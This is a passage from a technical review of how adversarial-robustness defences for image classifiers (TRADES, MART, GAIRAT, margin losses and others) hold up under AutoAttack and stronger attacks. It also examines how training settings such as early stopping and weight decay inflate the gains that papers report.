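Croce and Hein drew a different lesson from the same history of broken defences. Even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines got their evaluations wrong, which Croce and Hein blame on the lack of a protocol that works without tuning. Their results support this, since AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, gave lower accuracy than the original paper reported for almost every published model they tried. But they offer it only as a minimal test for new defences and say it is not the ultimate attack.

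The two positions are compatible, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. It is still unclear how much a good AutoAttack score proves. Both groups tested a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the network's output jump. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. FAB did not fool the network on any extra images, but Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. With twice the queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. An attack written for this defence lowers it to 0%. AutoAttack showed that the original claim was false, but its 18.50% figure still overstated the defence's robustness.

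Five of the thirteen defences do not fit AutoAttack at all because they try to detect adversarial examples, and AutoAttack has no objective for evading a detector. A defence can also be designed to defeat AutoAttack. Random outputs can make FAB and Square Attack fail, and adding a component that hides the gradients makes APGD fail too. A program can automate part of the search for a better attack by trying combinations of known algorithms, objectives and simplified copies of the network, but only if somebody has already supplied the right components.

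### Adapting the attack to a training loss

An added loss term is much easier to test than most of those thirteen defences. The term is used only during training, so the trained model is usually an ordinary differentiable network with the same architecture as the baseline, and the attacker has nothing to bypass or approximate. Adapting the attack then mostly means choosing the objective, target classes, step size and number of restarts to suit the term's effect on the network.

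Two of the thirteen defences, both by Pang and colleagues, work mainly through the training loss. One replaces cross-entropy with a loss built around fixed class centres, and the other adds a term that makes the members of an ensemble differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues' overview links the first to changing the attack's objective and trying other optimisers, and the second only to trying other optimisers. The attack's objective can greatly change the measured accuracy. On the class-centre network without adversarial training, accuracy under APGD was 89.48% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 0.00% when it maximised targeted DLR.

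The known failures suggest where to look first:

| What the term may change | How a standard attack can fail | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the logits | The cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero | DLR, or cross-entropy with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Lead over the strongest wrong class | The attack chases a rival that training has pushed away | One targeted run for each wrong class |
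| Arrangement of many classes | The nine chosen targets leave out the easiest one | More targets |
| Smoothness of the loss surface | Runs end on low peaks | Several step sizes, many restarts, more Square Attack queries |
| Behaviour at the training limit | The network resists only perturbations like those it trained on | Several perturbation limits, with multi-step attacks |

A penalty on the size of the input gradient could weaken PGD without making the model more robust, because PGD follows that gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) addresses this concern by noting that parts of AutoAttack don't maximize cross-entropy. It also tests its main model with AutoAttack's "plus" version, which adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks. This raised the attack's success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation. The result is decent evidence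 against a problem with the attack's objective, but weaker evidence against a rugged loss surface, since the added attacks also rely on gradients.

Some methods add a component that stays in the network at test time. Kanai and colleagues, for example, limit the logits with a bounded function. The attack has to go through that function like any other layer.

### Signs that an attack has failed

In the failures described so far, Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks, the score kept falling with more restarts, or the loss did not rise steadily with the perturbation. The best step size can also indicate a problem. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with a fixed step of twice the limit, it did much worse than smaller steps on most models. On a few it did best, and these account for the cases in which APGD on the Carlini–Wagner or DLR loss did worse than PGD by more than a point. With steps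 that large, PGD resembles a random search partly guided by the gradient. If it does best, the loss surface is probably unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

Running an attack with a very large perturbation limit tests it against a known bound on accuracy. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then predict the same class for all of them, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. Any higher score proves that the attack failed. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* applies a similar test and finds that accuracy falls smoothly to 0% as the limit grows. Passing this test is only weak evidence that an attack is strong, because an attack can work at a huge limit and still miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

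Since September 2021, AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The checks look for random outputs, gradients that are exactly zero, and images on which Square Attack succeeds after the white-box attacks have failed. A warning means the score needs further testing, not that the defence is broken.

RobustBench reduces the risk of a misleading AutoAttack score by restricting which models it accepts. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradient with respect to the input, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Its maintainers argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A network trained with an extra loss term normally satisfies all three rules, so it is among the models for which AutoAttack is most reliable. The leaderboard also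 accepts outside evaluations, and if another attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, that figure becomes the model's best known robust accuracy.

### Attacks newer than AutoAttack

AutoAttack is now six years old, and researchers have published stronger or cheaper attacks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). It maximises $p_{\max}-p_y$, the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. The gradient of this objective is a mixture of two familiar ones:

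$$\nabla(p_{\max}-p_y)=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

The first part lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises the probability of the most probable wrong class. The first part dominates while the wrong class has a low probability, and the attack concentrates on that class as its probability rises. PMA works on only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then switches to the difference between them.

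Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the most robust models from RobustBench. Accuracy under PMA was usually within a few tenths of a point of accuracy under AutoAttack, and they reported that PMA took 3% of the running time. Adding a targeted version of APGD to PMA gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every model, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of AutoAttack's time. They also ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy fell below the AutoAttack score by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine of these models and by 0.99 points on the tenth.

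These results suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of current methods on well-trained models, and that PMA mainly saves time. But a new loss may produce a different kind of model. Like cross-entropy, PMA's objective depends on the scale of the logits, and its gradient can vanish. PMA alone would therefore be a poor test of a loss that inflates the logits.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to testing at a single perturbation limit. They build their ensembles from attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation on each image. One evaluation then gives the accuracy at every limit, which is the share of images whose smallest known perturbation exceeds that limit. A greedy algorithm divides a fixed budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks. Each forward or backward pass through the network counts as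 one query.

On 13 models not used to build the ensembles, the new ensembles with the largest budget were slightly weaker than AutoAttack under L-infinity, with scores 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 depending on the model. Under L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), the new ensembles scored 1.5 points lower on average. They are therefore no stronger a test for the usual CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, but they show whether a new loss helps only near the limit used in training.

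Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to reject a weak candidate early. If its curve after 4,000 queries is below the baseline's curve after 12,000, further queries can only lower it more, so stopping there saves two thirds of the query budget. However, the baseline's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further. The shortcut is therefore better for predicting the result of the full evaluation than for establishing which model is more robust.

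All the attacks in these ensembles use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. An added loss term can unintentionally obscure gradients, so a test of a new loss still needs Square Attack or another gradient-free attack.

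## Which loss extensions kept their gains under stronger attacks?

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The study tested TRADES, LLR, CURE and several other extensions of adversarial training, but it covers none of the losses published since.

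Croce and Hein mostly attacked the developers' own weights but retrained a few models from published code. Some original scores came from only part of the test set, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Scores before and after AutoAttack

An extension keeps its gain if it keeps its lead over plain adversarial training, here the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues, when AutoAttack tests both. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the gain was lost, because PGD-AT also fell, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The last two columns give each extension's lead over PGD-AT in percentage points, first from the published scores and then from the AutoAttack scores. All models are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, except that TRADES used 0.031, about 1% smaller.

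| Method | Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Reported lead | AutoAttack lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | +9.4 | +9.0 |
| LLR | WRN-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Metric learning (Mao and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 0 | 0 |
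| MMC with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | +8.0 | −0.6 |
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| CURE | WRN-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% | −5.6 | −5.5 |
| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | +13.6 | −7.4 |
| Adversarial interpolation | WRN-28-10 | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | +21.7 | −7.6 |

Mao and colleagues add a term that pulls the internal features of an attacked image towards those of its own class and away from those of other classes. MMC is the loss built around fixed class centres. MMA is meant to increase each image's distance to the decision boundary by adjusting the size of its training perturbation. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation mainly change how training generates the attacked images, so they are not strictly added loss terms.

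The networks also differ in size. WRN-34-10 is a wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. MMA's WRN-28-4 has about an eighth as many weights, since the number of weights grows with the square of the width, and MMC's ResNet-32 is smaller still. Their small deficits therefore don't prove that these losses harm robustness. But network size can't explain why MMA's and MMC's scores fell by 5.7 and 11.5 points when the baseline's fell by 3.0.

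TRADES, LLR and the metric-learning term kept almost all of their lead over the baseline or increased it, while every other method that had led the baseline fell behind it. LLR's lead grew because its published evaluation had already used attacks about as strong as AutoAttack, while the Mądry model's published score was too high. CURE, which trains without any attack, started behind PGD-AT and the gap hardly changed, so its curvature penalty gives real robustness, though less than adversarial training does.

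MMA did better in other settings. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, its accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.40%, while the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues scored 88.50%. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, its accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point, to 66.09%. A loss that holds up under one threat model can therefore lose several points under another.

### TRADES and MART in the same training setup

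A weak test attack can't explain the gains that held up under stronger attacks, but different training settings still could. In the same study, a plain PGD-AT model trained with early stopping scored 53.42%, slightly more than TRADES or LLR, although it used a larger network.

Tack and colleagues made a closer comparison by training PGD-AT, TRADES and MART as baselines for their consistency term, with the same schedule and basic image augmentations. The table gives results for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

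| Network and loss | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 83.43% | 52.67% | 50.66% | 47.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.13% | 53.85% | 51.71% | 49.32% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 77.00% | 54.74% | 49.26% | 46.74% |
| WRN-34-10, PGD-AT | 87.55% | 55.65% | 54.45% | 51.24% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.30% | 57.20% | 55.08% | 53.02% |
| WRN-34-10, MART | 83.98% | 57.22% | 53.21% | 50.62% |

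TRADES beat PGD-AT under every attack on both networks. Under AutoAttack, it led by 1.7 and 1.8 points, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 and 3.3 points lower. Its score on the larger network, 53.02%, is almost the same as the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured for the original TRADES model. The nine-point lead in the earlier table is therefore mostly due to the Mądry model's low score. Just under two points is a better estimate of what the TRADES loss itself adds.

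MART had the best PGD score and the worst AutoAttack score on both networks. It beat PGD-AT by 2.1 and 1.6 points on the two networks under PGD but trailed it by 0.9 and 0.6 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was much lower. The order had already reversed under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not use cross-entropy, so the attack's objective matters more here than its number of steps. Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy may also have raised MART's PGD score and lowered its other scores.

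Tack and colleagues' results under the stronger test don't support the advantage MART showed under PGD. They also don't establish that MART is worse than PGD-AT, because deficits of less than a point could change with another random seed, and Tack and colleagues were not trying to re-evaluate MART.

### Why feature scattering fell below plain adversarial training

Croce and Hein also published the accuracy under each individual attack. Comparing the accuracies under APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted DLR and targeted DLR shows which part of a standard test fails.

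| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| LLR | 55.70% | 55.46% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| MMA | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 57.07% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
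| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

For feature scattering, replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the attack lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, and choosing the target classes lowered it by another 11.7. APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.42%, above the 60.6% in the original paper. The original paper's attack was therefore already doing as well as cross-entropy allowed, and a better optimiser would not have exposed the problem.

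MMC and MMA each had only one of these two problems. On the adversarially trained MMC model, changing the objective lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, and the targets lowered it by only a further 1.1. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the weakness of standard attacks on MMC to gradients that hold only very close to the image. On MMA, changing the objective had no effect, but the targets lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. A plausible reason is that MMA moves the nearest boundary away from the image, so the strongest wrong class is no longer the easiest to reach.

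Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did on feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and MMC, which is a sign of gradient masking. On MMA it lowered accuracy less, so comparing the two attacks would have missed the problem. Even on feature scattering, Square Attack left accuracy more than 20 points too high. Good scores under both PGD and Square Attack are therefore weak evidence for a new loss.

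This weakens some of the evidence for small logits. Kanai and colleagues report that logit squeezing and label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) can improve adversarial training, and that their bounded logit function does as well or better. Their main tests used PGD, SPSA and Square Attack, none of which would have revealed the weakness of feature scattering.

Of the 49 models, 21 had lower accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy than their original papers reported, and 45 did under targeted DLR. Cross-entropy alone exposed a few of the worst cases. Robust accuracy for a model trained with Mustafa and colleagues' loss, which restricts hidden features, fell from a reported 32.32% to 8.16% under APGD on cross-entropy and 0.28% under AutoAttack. For a model trained with Chan and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input,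 it fell from 15.5% to 2.06% and 0.26%. The two models' clean accuracies were 89.16% and 93.79%, respectively.

### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

GAIRAT gives more weight to training images that the attack fools quickly. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that this raises robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy, and conjectures that the two need not trade off.

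A few months later, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, trained a new model with the method's published code. They used only the CIFAR-10 training images, because the original model had also been trained on extra images with machine-made labels. Their main attack was standard PGD, except that it multiplied the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 worked best against GAIRAT.

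The table gives accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five random starts, with perturbations limited to 0.031. The middle score for each method comes from its own published evaluation. Friendly adversarial training, the third method, trains on the least harmful perturbation that still causes a misclassification.

| Method | Clean | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.62% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
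| Friendly adversarial training | 88.18% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Multiplying the logits weakened the attack on the first two networks but strengthened it on GAIRAT, whose 4.2-point lead over PGD-AT became a 2.8-point deficit. AutoAttack could lower the PGD-AT score further, as it lowered the Mądry model's score to 44.04%. But GAIRAT already scores below 44.04% under a much simpler attack, and a stronger attack can only reduce its score further.

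Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to stronger gradients, but this does not fully explain it, because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative and discards its size. A change in the gradient's direction seems more likely. Increasing the cross-entropy loss pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. With logits of (0.5, 0.3, 0), where the first class is correct, the two wrong classes receive 57% and 43% of that push. Multiplying the logits by ten gives (5, 3, 0), and the second class then receives 95%. If GAIRAT produces small logits, multiplying them would therefore concentrate the attack on the class most likely to overtake the correct one. Hitaj and colleagues did not report the size of the logits, so this is a guess.

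More attack steps did not expose GAIRAT's weakness. Its developers had pointed to a test with 200 very small steps, which barely lowered the accuracy. For adversarial logit pairing, by contrast, running PGD for longer was nearly enough to expose the weakness.

The original GAIRAT model, trained with extra data, scored 59% under AutoAttack. In the 2020 study, a model by Carmon and colleagues, who introduced that kind of extra data, scored 59.53% without GAIRAT's weights. The extra data can therefore account for GAIRAT's whole lead over the Mądry model.

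### A consistency term with a smaller gain

The term of Tack and colleagues penalises disagreement between two attacked copies of an image. They added it to three training losses and tested each combination with AutoAttack themselves. The table gives the change in points from adding their method, again for the best checkpoints:

| Base loss and network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
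| PGD-AT, ResNet-18 | +1.8 | +4.7 | +1.4 |
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-10 | +2.4 | +5.3 | +2.8 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | +1.4 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| MART, ResNet-18 | +4.9 | +5.7 | +2.2 |
| MART, WRN-34-10 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +2.7 |

The gain was smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD in every row. About half of it remained for PGD-AT on the larger network, and none for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the gain fell from 2.6 points under PGD to 0.1 under AutoAttack. But clean accuracy rose in all six rows, which is unusual for a method meant to improve robustness. With TRADES on WRN-34-10, the method raises clean accuracy by 3.6 points with no measurable loss of robust accuracy.

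Even the surviving gain can't be credited to the loss term alone, because the new method used AutoAugment and the baseline didn't. Tack and colleagues separated the two effects for PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 at the end of training. Under PGD with 100 steps, accuracy was 44.86% with crops and flips, 55.18% with AutoAugment, and 56.38% with AutoAugment and the consistency term. The term therefore added 1.2 points of the total 11.5-point gain. It also raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 86.45%. They report no AutoAttack score for AutoAugment alone, and the term's 1.2-point advantage under PGD could easily disappear under that stronger attack.

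The form of the consistency term matters. When Tack and colleagues penalised disagreement between two clean copies instead of two attacked ones, clean accuracy rose to 88.01%, but accuracy under PGD attack fell to 53.11%, lower than with no consistency term.

Whether the consistency method beat adversarial weight perturbation also depended on the attack. Weight perturbation scored 55.39% under PGD, a point less than the consistency method, but led by a point under AutoAttack, 49.60% to 48.57%. Its clean accuracy was only 80.34%, compared with 86.45% for the consistency method.

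### Combinations that weaken adversarial training

Many of the combined defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined were less robust than adversarial training alone, and their overview links three of the thirteen defences to this problem. None of the three is simply an extra loss term, but they show that an addition can undo the benefit of adversarial training.

The most extreme drop was for k-winners-take-all, which is an activation function rather than a loss. Its developers claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16% with a stronger attack. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with ordinary activations scored 43.21% in the AutoAttack study after single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute.

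Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the lead of the correct class along a random direction and found that it changed in sudden jumps, even for perturbations of less than 0.1%. The surface was roughly flat between jumps, so the gradient at one point couldn't be used to predict the lead beyond the next jump. Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step and needed only 100 steps.

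The same jumps would have misled PGD during training, so the network probably learned from images that were hardly harder than random noise.

ME-Net, which adds a randomised step that reconstructs each image before classification, is a milder case. With adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy was 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3% on 1,000 test images. This is above the 18.2% for ME-Net without adversarial training but far below the 44.04% for the Mądry model. Its clean accuracy was 84.9%, so better performance on ordinary images did not compensate for its weaker robustness.

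Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all thirteen defences. One team did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues caution that some version of these techniques may still improve robustness, but a strong adaptive evaluation would need to support that claim.

### Margin losses in 2025

A failure of the same kind appeared in 2025, five years after AutoAttack made it easy to detect. Brooks and colleagues tested the Elsayed margin loss, DyART and their hybrids of the two on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16, an older and smaller image network. These losses replace PGD-AT and do not extend it. For each method, the table gives the network with the highest accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy:

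| Training loss | Clean | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Elsayed margin with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same, exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Elsayed margin, measured with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
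| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The network with λ = 1,000 scored almost 16 points higher than DyART under the cross-entropy attack but had essentially no robustness. Raising λ from 25 to 1,000 increased the score by 22 points under that attack but by only 0.13 under AutoAttack. This fits the suspicion that the simple margin loss inflates the logits. Testing the same networks with DLR alone, or with rescaled logits, would confirm or refute this.

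Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the simple variants gain nothing under AutoAttack, but they still conclude that a burn-in period and an exponential loss improve robustness. Only the results under the cross-entropy attack support that conclusion. Their other positive conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the margin matters, has better support because DyART uses such a gradient and is the only method that kept its gain. But they did not test the simple loss with only this gradient added, so DyART's gain may come from a combination of its parts.

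There is no PGD-AT score on the same network to compare with DyART's 33.24%. The original DyART used ten million synthetic images and averaged the weights over training, but Brooks and colleagues left out both to isolate the effect of the loss. DyART's robustness also depended heavily on the training settings. In the same search, the DyART network with the best clean accuracy scored 84.89% on clean images, 18.77% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

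## How much of a reported gain comes from a weak baseline?

TRADES led the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues by nine points under AutoAttack, but by less than two when Tack and colleagues trained models with both losses on the same schedule. Most of the nine points must therefore come from how Mądry and colleagues trained their network. The 3.9% ImageNet baseline for adversarial logit pairing was a more extreme case. The two best-studied causes of a weak baseline are training for too long and choosing too small a weight decay.

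### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse on test images as training continues. Adversarially trained ones get much worse, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, discovered. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs and lowering the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

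| Dataset and limit | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. Choosing that checkpoint by its score on the test images would give the method information it should not have, so Rice and colleagues chose it by its score on 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on them.

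They also tried to prevent the overfitting instead of stopping training before it began. Penalties on the weights, cutout (erasing a patch of each training image) and mixup (blending pairs of images) each left the final network 1.9 to 8.3 points less robust than early stopping did. Gentler learning-rate schedules only lowered peak robust accuracy. Only adding half a million extra images clearly helped, raising the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

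### Does early stopping match TRADES?

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the published TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. It therefore avoids most of the overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, a drop similar to PGD-AT's. The two methods are within about a point of each other if both stop early or if neither does, but an early-stopped TRADES leads a fully trained PGD-AT by about seven points.

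Early-stopped PGD-AT scored 57.7% under the 20-step PGD attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone can match almost all the recent gains over PGD-AT.

This claim is slightly too strong. The best model from Rice and colleagues scores 53.42% on RobustBench, just above TRADES at 53.08%, but it uses a larger network. It is a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as the WRN-34-10 used for TRADES and has about four times as many weights. Doubling the width raised PGD-AT by 1.1 points for Pang and colleagues, and by 1.7 for Gowal and colleagues (2020) in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The method of Rice and colleagues would therefore score about 52% on a WRN-34-10, roughly a point less than TRADES. A better-trained baseline removes most, but not all,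 of the nine-point lead.

### Twenty-one methods with different settings

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping could not be the whole explanation, because the PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues was much more robust than the original even without it. They went through papers and code to see what else differed, and tabulated the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 methods:

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
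|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Training length | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 images |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 (4 methods), 0.0002 (9), 0.0005 (8) |
| Early stopping of training | 2 methods |

The two methods that used early stopping were TRADES and the PGD-AT of Rice and colleagues. Papers usually report the network architecture prominently but treat the settings in this table as details.

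To find out how much the details matter, Pang and colleagues trained PGD-AT many times, changing one setting at a time. They always kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, so early stopping was part of every run. These are their results for a WRN-34-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| PGD-AT setting | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with weight decay 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
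| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | 87.38% | 51.93% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| AdamW optimiser | 80.72% | 45.79% |

Weight decay had the most troubling effect. Lowering it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced robust accuracy by almost six points but changed clean accuracy by only 0.2, so a researcher who checked a baseline by its clean accuracy would miss the problem. Networks with a small weight decay learned faster at first and overfitted sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tried lowering the learning rate much earlier, before overfitting began, but those networks were still less robust than the one with a weight decay of 0.0005.

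While PGD alters the images during training, batch normalisation can use the statistics of the current batch (training mode) or its stored averages (evaluation mode). Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues used training mode, and the TRADES code uses evaluation mode. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. A paper that uses evaluation mode for its new method and training mode for the baseline could easily report the extra clean accuracy as a better trade-off.

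Moderate label smoothing added 0.5 to 1 point. Because smoothing can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues tested the gain with 1,000-step PGD and a black-box attack, and it mostly held. But Gowal and colleagues tried five amounts of smoothing on their own network and found no clear pattern, with scores between 50.3% and 51.3%.

Adam's six-point deficit may partly reflect the choice of learning rate, since Pang and colleagues report only one initial value for it, 0.0001.

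### The matched gain of TRADES

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES at two of these weight decays, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the setting. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with batch normalisation in training mode and a limit of 8/255 throughout:

| Network and weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 |
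| WRN-34-10, 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | +2.15 |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | +0.96 |

On the smaller network, TRADES adds 2.2 points when both it and the baseline use a weight decay of 0.0002, and 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But if a group trains TRADES at 0.0005 and takes its baseline from another group that used 0.0002, it will report a gain of 53.83 − 48.72 = 5.1 points. With the settings swapped, TRADES appears to lower the score by about 1.3 points (50.94 − 52.19). All four scores are correct and come from real networks, but mismatched weight decay can make TRADES look like a large improvement or a small loss.

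Raising the weight decay improved PGD-AT by 3.5 points and TRADES by 2.9. In this experiment, the weight decay setting mattered more than the choice of loss.

The matched gains are probably not due to chance. The standard deviation was 0.10 points across five TRADES runs with different random seeds and 0.23 across ten PGD-AT runs by Gowal and colleagues, so the difference between two single runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.25. A gain of 1.6 points is much larger than that. However, the difference between 1.6 and 2.2 is too small to establish that TRADES helps less when weight decay is higher. On a ResNet-18 the matched gain was only 0.45 points, which one pair of runs can barely distinguish from zero. TRADES also lowered clean accuracy in each of these comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.3 points.

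The same numbers give a rough account of the nine-point lead. The model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. A PGD-AT network with the same architecture and weight decay, retrained by Pang and colleagues with early stopping, scores 48.72%. Raising the weight decay brings it to 52.19%, and changing the loss to TRADES brings it to 53.83%. The loss therefore accounts for 1.6 of 9.8 points, or about a sixth. (The first step includes a shorter schedule and new code as well as early stopping, so it can't be credited to early stopping alone.)

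The benefit of raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 varies between studies. Pang and colleagues found a difference of almost six points, but Gowal and colleagues measured 50.72% at 0.0001 and 50.80% at 0.0005 on a WRN-28-10. In the latter study, removing weight decay lowered the result by 5.1 points, and raising it to 0.005 lowered it by 3.2. The two studies used different schedules, network depths and software, and neither explains the disagreement. The disagreement suggests that copying one good value from another paper is not enough to make a baseline strong.

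### Weight averaging and other changes of similar size

Gowal and colleagues also studied existing adversarial training rather than a new loss, varying nearly everything in the training setup to see how far the method could go. Their evaluation combined two versions of Auto-PGD with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On two published models, its results were within a tenth of a point of AutoAttack's.

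Their most useful discovery was weight averaging. During training, the program keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and after every step moves it slightly towards the current weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

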